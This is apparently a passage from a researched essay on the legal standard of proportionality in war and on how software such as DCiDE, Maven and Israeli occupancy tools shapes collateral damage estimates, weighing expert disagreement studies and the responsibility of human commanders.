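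Judges can also go wrong by looking only at the harm. In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges found it disproportionate to shell a residential area in the hope of hitting a Croatian Serb leader. The appeal judges criticised them for not concretely assessing the military advantage.

### The reasonable commander

Because the law sets no ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal's prosecutor suggested this standard in 2000. It accepted that commanders with different training, experience and national histories might disagree in close cases, but thought many would agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate.

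The judges in the Galić case similarly asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. An honest but unreasonable belief that casualties would not be excessive is therefore not enough.

The Quebec experts disagreed about how objective this standard is. One considered it inherently subjective, even for a commander acting rationally and in good faith. Another replied that people's decisions are always partly subjective, but that the law has to aim at objective criteria. Some proposed separating a state's obligations from an individual's guilt. Under this approach, an army that puts an untrained officer in charge of a difficult attack may have broken the rule even if the officer has committed no crime. This distinction is useful because it stops an army from using an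 officer's inexperience as an excuse when it could have prevented that inexperience.

They also disagreed about the word "military". One expert wanted to drop it because it came from criminal law. Several others would keep it because the person deciding needs military training to understand the advantage. Outside the meeting, the German lawyer Michael Bothe had argued that the test is unsatisfactory unless it defines the commander in more civilian terms. Soldiers are better at judging a target's value to an operation, but that doesn't make them better at judging how many civilian deaths it would justify.

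A more basic complaint was that reasonableness alone is hardly a standard. One expert observed that judges must also be reasonable but have legal definitions and criteria to apply. Some participants regretted that states had published so little about what they consider excessive.

One expert described a scenario in which an attack would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of Islamic State, and two junior commanders, but would also kill about 15 civilians and damage a nearby school. The expert saw no clear answer to whether the attack would be proportionate. Another wondered whether this showed that the rule was imprecise, but most thought the law could work while leaving commanders a margin of judgment.

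Some armed forces narrow that margin with a grid. Staff grade the harm and the advantage as low, medium or high and read off the result. High harm for a low advantage is excessive, and some other combinations go to a senior officer. Many of the experts found such grids useful for supporting a commander's decision but not for replacing it. Zając objects that a grid only moves the vagueness, so people argue about "moderate" instead of "excessive". That is true, but staff who use a grid must commit to a grade for the advantage, which a superior can then challenge.

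### Proposals to write the judgment into rules

Most of the debate about codifying proportionality concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. A decision-support system that recommended whether to strike would raise the same problem, because somebody would still have to specify the weighing well enough for software to do it.

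#### Schmitt, Thurnher and Sassòli

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in the law of war, argued in 2013 that machines could estimate collateral damage much as the existing methodology does. They considered military advantage harder to assess because it depends so much on context. They proposed that people set a conservative maximum level of collateral damage in advance for a type of target and adjust it as the fighting developed. In the formula, people would supply k × V and the machine would supply H.

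Marco Sassòli, a Swiss law professor who attended the Quebec meeting, was also open in principle to machines applying the law, but stressed that military advantage changes quickly. It depends on the commander's plans and on what both sides are doing at the time, so a machine would need constant updates about the whole operation. He also saw a need for more objective criteria, which would help human commanders too.

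#### Zając's three routes

Zając accepts that the machines he discusses cannot judge whether harm is excessive. He asks whether people can make that judgment for them ahead of time, and proposes three ways to do so.

One proposal is to use autonomous weapons only at sea, in the air, or in places such as deserts and fortified zones, where there is usually no civilian harm to weigh. This is the safest proposal, but it does not cover towns, where proportionality matters most. It also depends on someone correctly judging that no civilians are present.

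A commander who knows a particular target's military value sets in advance how much collateral damage is acceptable for a strike within a limited period. When the weapon arrives, it estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within that limit. Zając sees this as an advantage over a human pilot, who might lower the estimate so that the strike can go ahead.

In a conventional war of attrition, commanders could set an acceptable level of collateral damage for each type of military hardware. Such standard figures would have some basis in practice, since soldiers in a platoon often value destroying a tank simply because the enemy will have one fewer.

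The scheme depends on dividing the judgment into parts that different people or machines can perform. The method for estimating collateral damage includes choices about how much risk to accept and whom to count, which Zając overlooks in calling the estimation "physics, not ethics". If the software's makers leave out passers-by, a commander who allows 5 casualties may unknowingly be allowing more.

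A limit set in advance can also go out of date. Zając replies that a pilot who has lost radio contact may act on old instructions too. But a pilot who sees the enemy officers drive away from the command post can call off the attack. A weapon that only compares casualties with a limit would react if more civilians arrived, but not if the officers left. This difference matters legally because, as the Quebec experts noted, the duty to cancel a disproportionate attack extends to the people who carry it out.

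Setting a fixed limit on civilian harm for each type of target has the same weakness, but more severely. A limit high enough for the tank on the road would be far too high for a tank that has broken down in a field. A low limit would be safer for civilians and would forbid some lawful attacks, which may be acceptable, but it could still permit an unlawful attack on equipment of almost no military value.

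#### The case for a human decision

Others maintain that the judgment is essentially human. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war implicitly requires human judgment in decisions to kill. Jeroen van den Boogaard, a Dutch military lawyer, would bar autonomous weapons from operational or strategic decisions without the commander's input, because the military advantage at those levels includes strategic and political factors.

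Part of this case rests on the limits of machines. Zając wrote in early 2023 that no software short of human intelligence could weigh harm against advantage. This is now a weak basis for the argument, because current AI models can discuss such cases in detail and give reasons for their answers, and they are improving quickly. Those reasons may be bad even when they are fluent, but a rule that depends on machines being unable to make this judgment may not last long.

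The argument from responsibility is stronger. Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. These people can explain themselves to a court and be punished, which would remain a reason for a person to decide even if software gave better answers. The argument still allows that person to use software or set a limit in advance, as long as someone has judged what the target is worth.

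### How far experts agree

All these positions make assumptions about how well people judge proportionality. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested this with an experiment on 1,483 people. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were:

- 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or the moral philosophy of war
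- 234 military officers from the United States and Israel
- 960 members of the American public

The researchers gave the experts two wartime scenarios and asked how much collateral damage to civilians would be legitimate in each. They then assessed whether the experts' answers converged and responded to relevant facts, and how well they resisted bias.

The experts responded well to relevant facts but did not reach reasonable agreement on the numbers. These results are compatible. In a hypothetical case, one officer would accept 5 civilian deaths for a minor target and 10 for a major one, while another would accept 50 and 100. Both respond to military advantage by doubling the figure for the major target, but their figures differ by a factor of ten. In the formula's terms, people may agree fairly well about which targets have a higher V and still disagree widely about k.

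*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, published online by Cambridge University Press (2024), reports an earlier experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged cases of targeted killing. Their judgments of proportionality also changed with facts that ought to matter.

The Israel Democracy Institute reports that answers in the larger study differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Daniel Statman, who helped to draft the Israeli military's ethical code, described Israeli officers as far less tolerant of civilian casualties than "their international counterparts". The only other officers in the study were American, so it supports a comparison only with them. Answers to two hypothetical scenarios are also weak evidence of how either army behaves in a war.

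The participants had less help than real commanders, who have staff, lawyers and knowledge of the operation. In Quebec, experts said that training on shared scenarios gives officers a common standard, though some recalled different militaries giving radically different answers to the same scenario. Training may therefore produce agreement within a military but not between militaries.

#### What the disagreement implies

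The experiment does not rule out a limit set in advance, as Schmitt and Thurnher, and separately Zając, propose, but it suggests that the limit will depend heavily on who sets it. Software would then apply one officer's view consistently. This could still be better than leaving each strike to whoever is on duty, particularly if reviewers can see the number and object to it. The price tag is harder to defend, because it needs a standard figure for a whole class of targets, and the experts failed to converge on that kind of figure. The experiment does not affect the proposal to fight only where there are no civilians, since nobody has to choose a number.

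Sassòli's hope for objective criteria has somewhat better support. If experts respond to the same facts, lawyers may be able to agree on which factors are relevant, even if they cannot agree on how much weight to give each one.

Training software on past human judgments would not remove the problem, because the software would reproduce the tendencies of the people who made them. A model trained on American officers' judgments might permit more civilian casualties than one trained on Israeli officers' judgments. Testing could show how closely each model matched the officers it was trained on, but not which group of officers was right.

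The results also weaken the argument that humans should make the decision because they are good at it. According to Quist in *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen add that relying too much on instinct and emotion exposes these decisions to strong psychological biases. The argument from responsibility still holds, because a person can be accountable for a decision that others would have made differently.

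*In Bello Proportionality* (De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), written by some of the study's researchers, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses more on the character of the person deciding than on a correct number. This may be good advice for training officers, but it gives a reviewer little to check after a strike.

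The rule can also be useful without an exact number. People who disagree about whether 5 or 50 deaths would be excessive may all reject 5,000, and ruling out only such extreme attacks still protects some civilians. The rule protects civilians much less in the middle of the range, where the al-Baghdadi case falls.

Cohen, who directs a programme on national security and democracy at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the process before an attack and on how the force investigates harm to civilians afterwards. For this to work, commanders would have to record what advantage they expected and why they thought it justified the harm. The Quebec experts believed that technologically advanced forces usually document their targeting decisions, but disagreed about whether to publish the records, even after a war. Some thought publication would show that a state took the law seriously, while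 others feared that future enemies would exploit it. Without such records, an outside reviewer may be able to reconstruct the casualty estimate but will have to guess how much military advantage the commander expected.

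## Which parts of the estimate software now performs

Experts disagree widely about how much civilian harm a military advantage can justify, but most of the work before that judgment is looking things up, measuring and multiplying. Computers have helped US analysts with this work for years, and newer systems do more. The command post example illustrates four jobs that software can do.

| Job | In the command post example | Public evidence that armed forces use it |
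|---|---|---|
| Drawing radii and doing the arithmetic | Draws the 30 m circle and calculates 7 casualties by day and 2 by night | Strong for US forces |
| Supplying inputs | Estimates how many people are in the house | Substantial for US and Israeli forces, but with few technical details |
| Searching for an acceptable attack | Tries other bombs, fuzes, aimpoints and hours until the estimate is low enough | Limited |
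| Rating the harm or recommending a decision | Decides whether 7 casualties would be excessive | Mostly research models |

A program that multiplies 1.2 by 3 raises few of the problems of one that decides whether 7 casualties are too many, but people often call all such software "AI targeting".

### Drawing the radii and doing the arithmetic

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) designed the methodology to work "with or without" an automated tool. The accredited software for assessing shielding was optional too.

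By 2019, the joint forces had made a program called DCiDE compulsory for analysing the collateral damage of physical weapons, according to an Air Force document from that year quoted by Defense Daily. The Pentagon later built DCiDE into a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), and told Defense Daily that this had made estimation more streamlined and automated.

*Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) on the 2025 fiscal year, describes the current tools. An analyst can use DIEE to determine a target's coordinates in three dimensions, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and produce the graphic for the commander. JTCG/ME's wider family of weapons-effects tools has about 18,000 user accounts and supported more than 500 strike packages that year.

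An update made DCiDE conform to edition 3160.01E of the instruction, which is newer than the 2021 edition. The newer edition does not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 2015 rules the software still applies.

The weapons data have improved since 2015, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that nobody had characterised the debris that a blast throws out. According to DOT&E, a multi-year test programme has measured the effects of bombs exploding underground or beneath buildings. The makers of DCiDE have used the results to improve its predictions of debris, craters, ground shock and blast pressure. This should make estimates for bombs with delay fuzes more accurate, but the tests provide no data on how many people are nearby.

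US Central Command told Defense Daily that the methodology is not "an algorithm or computer program", and that tools such as DCiDE need direct input from trained analysts. An August 2026 course syllabus supports this, listing the casualty worksheet and the radius tables among its materials alongside DCiDE (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026). Analysts who have done the calculation by hand are probably more likely to notice an absurd result.

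Automating the arithmetic prevents errors such as forgetting to round up. Software could also quickly repeat the command post calculation with the house two metres closer or the concrete wall removed, but public descriptions of DCiDE do not mention such checks.

It is unclear whether DCiDE or DIEE has reduced civilian casualties. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that isolating one tool's effect was "generally not practical" because casualties have so many causes. Larry Lewis, an author of the Joint Staff's 2010 study of civilian casualties, strongly disagreed, and said that the gap between predicted and actual harm made statistics on a tool's effect necessary. The spokesman has a point that it is hard to credit one program with lives saved, but checking whether the program's predictions come true is simpler.

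### Supplying the inputs

The casualty estimate depends far more on the number of people in the house than on whether a person or software does the calculation. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's former targeting chief, told Defense Daily that his staff used historical census figures for Iraq in 2003. He was sure the figures were very old, which gave the models a built-in bias. He later worked with a US university on tools to improve the data, for instance by aggregating phone data to see when people were in an area.

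Palantir, which builds the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, sells tools that supply inputs of this kind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two that the company demonstrated in 2025.

The first, the Collateral Concern Check, requires an operator to search within a set distance of a proposed target for places where civilians might be, which the methodology calls collateral objects. The search always includes the no-strike list, and a command can add other data, such as phone locations or photographs from social media. Such a search might have found the school in Minab through its website if someone had connected the right data source.

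The command also chooses the search distance and the number of checks. Palantir's public description does not tie the distance to the official effects radii. If an operator searched within 50 m when the effects radius was 100 m, the check could miss an occupied house inside the hazard area.

The second tool, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans images, documents and other material for signs of civilians. A person confirms or rejects each detection, and later checks can include the confirmed ones. A Palantir engineer said it could track "transient civilian presences", the passers-by whom the 2015 method leaves out.

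CNA, a US research organisation, proposes similar uses in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. Software could monitor the area around a target and send an alert if more people arrived, or flag differences between the current scene and the one analysts used for their estimate. Both ideas address known weaknesses of the methodology without requiring software to judge the target's value.

Other models estimate harm that the casualty worksheet does not cover. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both a military site and a town. A model of the power grid could estimate how long an outage would last and which hospitals and water pumps would fail. This would give a commander a better idea of the foreseeable harm. But the model may miss improvised repairs and informal supply routes. Geairon also notes that there is little public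 documentation of how militaries use these tools or of their technical details.

A detection is also more informative than the absence of one. If software finds four people in a courtyard, the analyst has a reason to count at least four, but there may be a family under the roof even if it finds nobody. The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). Current models are presumably much better, but they still cannot detect people whom a roof hides from the camera.

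When software correctly detects a vehicle, someone may still have to establish who is inside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm labourer, said that he lost an arm and that two friends travelling with him died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

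### What is public about Maven

The Maven Smart System combines information from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which is meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the armed forces. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

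"Supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, a human officer reviews the system's recommendations and either authorises a strike or forwards the target for further approval. Anthropic's Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts.

Hudson, citing The Washington Post, describes a larger role in which Maven and Claude processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets. But The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as creating a target, since a ranked list of coordinates is close to a list of targets even if an officer has to approve each entry. Another model may do this work now, because President Trump ordered agencies in late February to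 phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

Much less is public about how Maven deals with collateral damage. No official description appears to answer these questions:

- Does Maven estimate collateral damage itself, or does it pass targets to analysts who use DIEE?
- Did the version that US forces used in Iran include Palantir's Collateral Concern Check?
- Do its models supply the number of occupants for the casualty estimate?
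- Did a certified analyst complete a formal estimate for each planned strike?

The answers would show whether AI changed the estimate or only the number of targets that needed one. If Maven only finds targets faster, analysts have more estimates to make in the same time. If it also supplies the occupancy figures, its errors can affect every estimate that uses them.

The command in charge of strikes may not know which ones used AI. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an investigation with Airwars, suggests that Abdul-Rahman, a student, was the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted strike. Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of 85 that reportedly used AI. It also said it had found no errors in the collateral damage estimate process. Staff can follow that process correctly and still get the number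 of casualties wrong, as they did at Hawija.

### Estimating occupancy in Gaza

More is known about Israeli practice in Gaza, mainly because officers talked to journalists. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported on software that estimated how many civilians were in a house. The magazine's sources said the software took the number of people who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that the military had often relied on phone use across the wider neighbourhood instead of close surveillance of the building.

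Suppose a block of flats had 40 residents before the war and phone use in the neighbourhood has fallen by three-quarters. The method gives an estimate of 10 occupants. If 10 residents remain and 30 displaced people have moved in, the true number is 40, four times the estimate.

Such errors are likely in a war, since people who leave one building often crowd into another. Phone use can also fall because a power cut has left batteries flat, and the software would then count people who are still at home as gone. Phone data can improve on an old census, as Garlasco had suggested, but a neighbourhood average is weak evidence about a single building.

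The military reportedly compared these estimates with preset casualty limits. Sources told +972 Magazine that in the early weeks of the war, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the limit for each high-level Hamas operative rose from one civilian to 15. The accounts differ on which rank the limit of 15 applied to, but all describe limits well above the zero that US forces used for most targets early in the campaign against Islamic State.

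With a limit of 20, an officer could approve the strike on the block of flats because the estimate was 10, although 40 people were inside. Software that produced a more accurate estimate would have prevented this, but it would not have prevented a strike on a building with exactly 20 people in it, because only a person with authority can change the limit.

A limit that depends on the target's rank is also much like the preset figures that Schmitt and Thurnher proposed for autonomous weapons. It assigns the same military advantage in advance to attacking anyone of a given rank, even though one junior militant may be about to launch a rocket and another may not have fought for months.

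The Israeli military disputed the picture these reports gave. It said that it assesses the military advantage and expected collateral damage of each target individually and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces acted lawfully. It also said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that human analysts make the final decision. This does not necessarily contradict the officers' accounts, since a person can make the final decision using a rough estimate and a high limit.

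Later findings support some of the concerns. Hudson notes that Human Rights Watch warned in September 2024 that Israel's digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data from May 2025 indicating that 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces in Gaza were civilians. That figure is hard to reconcile with careful protection of civilians, but it does not show how many died because the software underestimated occupancy, because the limits were high, or for other reasons.

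### Searching for an acceptable attack

Software could work through the choices of weapon and fuze at Levels 2 to 4 much faster than an analyst. For example, 4 bombs, 2 fuzes, 12 headings, 5 aimpoints and a choice of day or night give 960 combinations. A program could check all of them, where an analyst might try a handful.

US software already does part of this. The weaponeering program JWS estimates the aimpoint, delivery conditions and number of weapons needed for the desired effect on the target, according to DOT&E. An initial integration with DIEE in fiscal year 2025 made it easier for analysts to move between choosing a weapon and checking its collateral damage, though in the public descriptions they still do this themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada also tested an AI tool that gave targeting teams "real-time recommendations",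 but it doesn't specify what the tool recommended.

An automatic search could help with the duty of precaution. An analyst may stop at the first attack option with a low harm estimate, but a program could keep searching and find the one with the lowest expected harm among those that would still destroy the target.

If the person who sets up the search asks only for an estimate below the cut-off value, the program may exploit flaws in the method. In the earlier example, the night estimate for the command post was 8 with the house 14 m from the aimpoint but only 2 with the house 16 m away. With a cut-off of 5, a program could bring the estimate below the cut-off by moving the aimpoint two metres, which would hardly change the danger to the people in the house. An analyst could do the same, but a program that tries every combination is much more likely to find such a loophole, even if nobody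 intended it to.

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a different goal for a hypothetical system, which would choose the option with the lowest ratio of expected harm to military advantage. If attack A has an expected harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and attack B has an expected harm of 1 and an advantage of 4, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.25. The system would choose A, although B has the lower expected harm.

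The law may allow that choice, because attackers do not have to take a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. But someone has to judge whether the extra advantage is worth the extra casualty. In this system, that judgment depends on the advantage scores of 10 and 4, so a search that looks purely technical already includes much of the proportionality question.

Congress has started to consider rules for this kind of software. Hudson reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence target development, weaponeering and recommendations to attack.

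### Rating the harm as excessive

No public evidence shows that US forces use software to judge whether expected harm is excessive. But researchers have built models intended to make this judgment, and these show what such software would need.

The system that Kwik and colleagues describe would classify an attack as legal if its expected harm divided by its military advantage did not exceed a threshold, p. This is essentially the earlier formula, with p in place of k, the number of casualties that one unit of advantage can justify. They make no claim about how engineers would build each part or whether the system is feasible. They set out to show that a programmer could write down the legal tests, and they succeed, but the hard part is finding values for advantage and p.

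#### How one model uses a number for advantage

Maathuis and Scharringa, in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, train a working model that combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A military advantage can therefore be partly "low" and partly "medium". The model also takes grades for civilian injuries and deaths and a yes or no for damage to civilian objects. One of its rules, in paraphrase, is that an attack is highly disproportional if injuries are low, deaths are high, objects are damaged and the advantage is very low.

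As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose someone scores the advantage of destroying the command post at 3 out of 10, and the casualty inputs fully match two rules that differ only in the advantage.

1. The model converts the score into grades. A score of 3 might be 0.6 "low" and 0.4 "medium".
2. It works out how strongly each rule applies. Here the strengths are 0.6 for the rule about low advantage and 0.4 for the rule about medium advantage.
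3. It scales the strengths so that they add up to 1, which they already do.
4. It multiplies each strength by the rule's output, where 0 means proportional and 1 means disproportional. If the outputs are 0.9 for low advantage and 0.2 for medium, the results are 0.54 and 0.08.
5. It adds these to get 0.62. With a dividing line at 0.5, the attack is disproportional.

If the score were 4, the grades might be 0.4 "low" and 0.6 "medium". The total would be 0.48, and the same attack would be proportional. A one-point difference in somebody's opinion of the target would reverse the result.

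Training adjusts the boundary between "low" and "medium" but does not determine the target's value. The model requires an advantage score as input, so the most difficult judgment is made outside the model.

The version that gave a yes-or-no answer and counted only physical harm was right in 72 percent of cases, but this fell to 64 percent when Maathuis and Scharringa included psychological harm. "Right" can only mean that the model's answer matched the label someone had given the case, because there is no independent list of correct answers about proportionality. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the model could reproduce those labels, and the experts in the study by Statman and colleagues did not agree closely enough to settle what the labels should be.

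The model is better than a commander's unexplained decision in one respect, because a reviewer can read its rule about high deaths and very low military advantage and object to it.

#### Other research models

Maathuis has worked on several related models. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (2020) describes an early one for cyber operations that drew on real and realistic operations and interviews with experts. Four experts evaluated it on two cases, too few to show how it would perform in general.

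*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, where the disruption could also cut off hospital systems. The simulation tracks the planner's trust in an AI assistant and how much authority the assistant has. The attack's military advantage depends partly on that authority, so when trust collapses and the assistant loses authority, the advantage turns negative. More authority for the AI therefore makes the attack look more proportionate, which is strange because disabling the air defences is worth the same to the pilots however much authority the planning software has.

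Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation* presents the most recent model, which represents attack decisions as cells on a 50-by-50 grid. A table of rules first labels each cell proportional or disproportionate according to its civilian harm and military advantage. Each cell then repeatedly takes the label that most of its eight neighbours have. This would be a poor way to assess a strike, because the law judges each attack on its own expected harm and advantage, though it might imitate how opinions spread among staff. The results are also hard to use, because the paper's text and its results table contradict each other on whether most cells end up proportional or disproportionate.

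A more modest approach is to use software to require precautions without judging whether an attack is proportionate. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) includes such a rule for attacks on an enemy's AI systems. If the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe", the decision must include a way to reduce the damage. The model also records which person is responsible for the assessment. The threshold is arbitrary, since a probability of 0.74 would not trigger the rule, but that person still makes the decision if the rule is wrong.

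### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of military AI argue that better information will protect civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Somalia is an early test of this claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites Manson's reporting that US special forces began using Maven at an air base there in December 2017.

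Airwars compared its records of strikes attributed to US forces for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the counts in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
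| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 extra deaths came from a higher average toll per strike. One would expect more strikes from software designed to find targets faster, but its supporters promise a lower toll per strike.

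The rules of engagement changed at about the same time, so the figures do not show that Maven caused either change. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded US special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

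The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period covers about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the two years after Maven would remove part of the problem, although the number of strikes would be small. It would still not separate the effect of Maven from the effects of heavier fighting and the change in who approved strikes.

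The Pentagon could make a better test possible by identifying which strikes used Maven, but Shabibi notes that this information remains classified for Iraq and Syria. He found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, though a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed in data this limited.

Repeating the comparison for newer software would be harder. US Africa Command has counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

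## Whether automating the estimate moves the judgment into it

In public descriptions of US targeting software, a person still approves each strike, but that person may not be the one who decides whether it goes ahead. Suppose a commander approves the night attack on the command post because the screen shows an estimate of 2 casualties, but would have refused at 8. The screen would have shown 8 if the software's makers had used error circles that cover 99 percent of misses instead of 90 percent. In that case, their choice of error circle determined whether the attack went ahead.

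Automation moves the judgment into the estimate if the software contains a choice that reasonable people could disagree about, the choice affects which strikes go ahead, and the person who approves the strikes cannot see or change it. The manual method also contains value choices, but anyone with the 2015 instruction can find the casualty factor of 0.25 and object to it.

Kate Devitt, who studies human-AI teams at the University of Queensland, worries about how this affects responsibility. She holds that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and controlled their own decision. She argues that layers of software can nudge or coerce operators into complying with an algorithm's assessment, and that society will probably punish those operators anyway.

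The judgment of proportionality could move into the estimate through its inputs, the search for an acceptable attack, the pace of the work, or people's deference to the number on the screen.

### Assumptions inside a learned input

An analyst who takes a population density from a table at least knows that it is a typical figure for a type of building. A model trained to predict occupancy gives a figure for one house. That figure looks more exact, but the assumptions behind it are harder to find.

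Suppose the evidence about a house next to a target supports an 80 percent chance that it is empty and a 20 percent chance that ten people are sheltering inside. To keep the example simple, assume that the strike would injure everyone in the house. The software's makers could reasonably display any of these figures:

| Figure displayed | Casualties | Result with a cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely number | 0 | Low |
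| Median | 0 | Low |
| Mean | 2 | Low |
| 90th percentile | 10 | High |

Each figure is a correct summary of the same evidence, but only the last would send the strike to a higher authority. An engineer may choose between them without noticing. The model's best prediction is the mean, 2, if the engineer trains it to minimise average squared error, and the median, 0, if the engineer uses average absolute error. That choice determines whether the commander learns that anyone might be in the house.

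Training data can also contain hidden assumptions. Devitt points out that if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected objects, the software will be worse at identifying protected objects. She also cites a medical model that learned to predict severe Covid from whether patients were lying down during their scans, because the sickest patients usually were. An occupancy model trained on peacetime data could similarly learn to treat a house with no phone activity as empty, which would be unreliable during a power cut.

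Human Rights Watch's warning about incomplete data and inexact estimates in Israel's digital tools concerns this kind of input. Even a careful commander cannot question an assumption that nobody has disclosed. A learned model may still be more accurate than the table it replaces, so disclosing and testing its assumptions is a better response than going back to the table.

### A search that stops at the threshold

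A program that searches hundreds of attack plans for a low collateral damage estimate can end up with one that is too low, even if it never exploits a loophole in the rules. Every estimate contains some random error, and the search tends to favor plans whose errors lower the estimate.

Suppose that every available plan would injure 8 people on average. The software's estimates are scattered around 8 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the cut-off is 5. The chance that the estimate for any one plan is 5 or lower is about 6.7 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans passes is:

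1 − (1 − 0.067)ⁿ

This is about 75 percent for 20 plans and 97 percent for 50. The program can then present a plan with an estimate of 5 or less, even though the strike would injure 8 people on average.

The effect would be smaller in practice. If the software has the wrong number of people in the house, all the plans share that error, so trying more of them adds little to the effect. Plans also differ in their real danger to civilians, and a search will often find a safer one. But errors in judging shielding or the effect of a new aimpoint can differ from plan to plan, and a search will favour the plans where these errors make the estimate too low.

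The commander may see only the plan that passed and not know that 49 others failed. Estimating the chosen plan again with a separate method could correct for this. In the example, the second estimate would usually be close to 8.

### Speed and volume

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, reports in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that some 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Officers could have had longer than that to weigh each strike, since many work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance. The pace matters more later in a war, when staff have to find and assess new targets as they go.

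Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that Maven gets information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. They also cite an earlier finding that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

When software speeds up the estimate, a team can use the time saved to handle more strikes or to spend longer judging each one. Suppose a team has ten hours, and each strike takes 55 minutes to estimate and 5 minutes to judge. The team can handle 10 strikes. If software cuts the estimate to 5 minutes, the team can handle 60 strikes with the same 5 minutes of judgment each, or the same 10 strikes with 55 minutes of judgment each. Commanders choose between these options when they set the tempo of the campaign.

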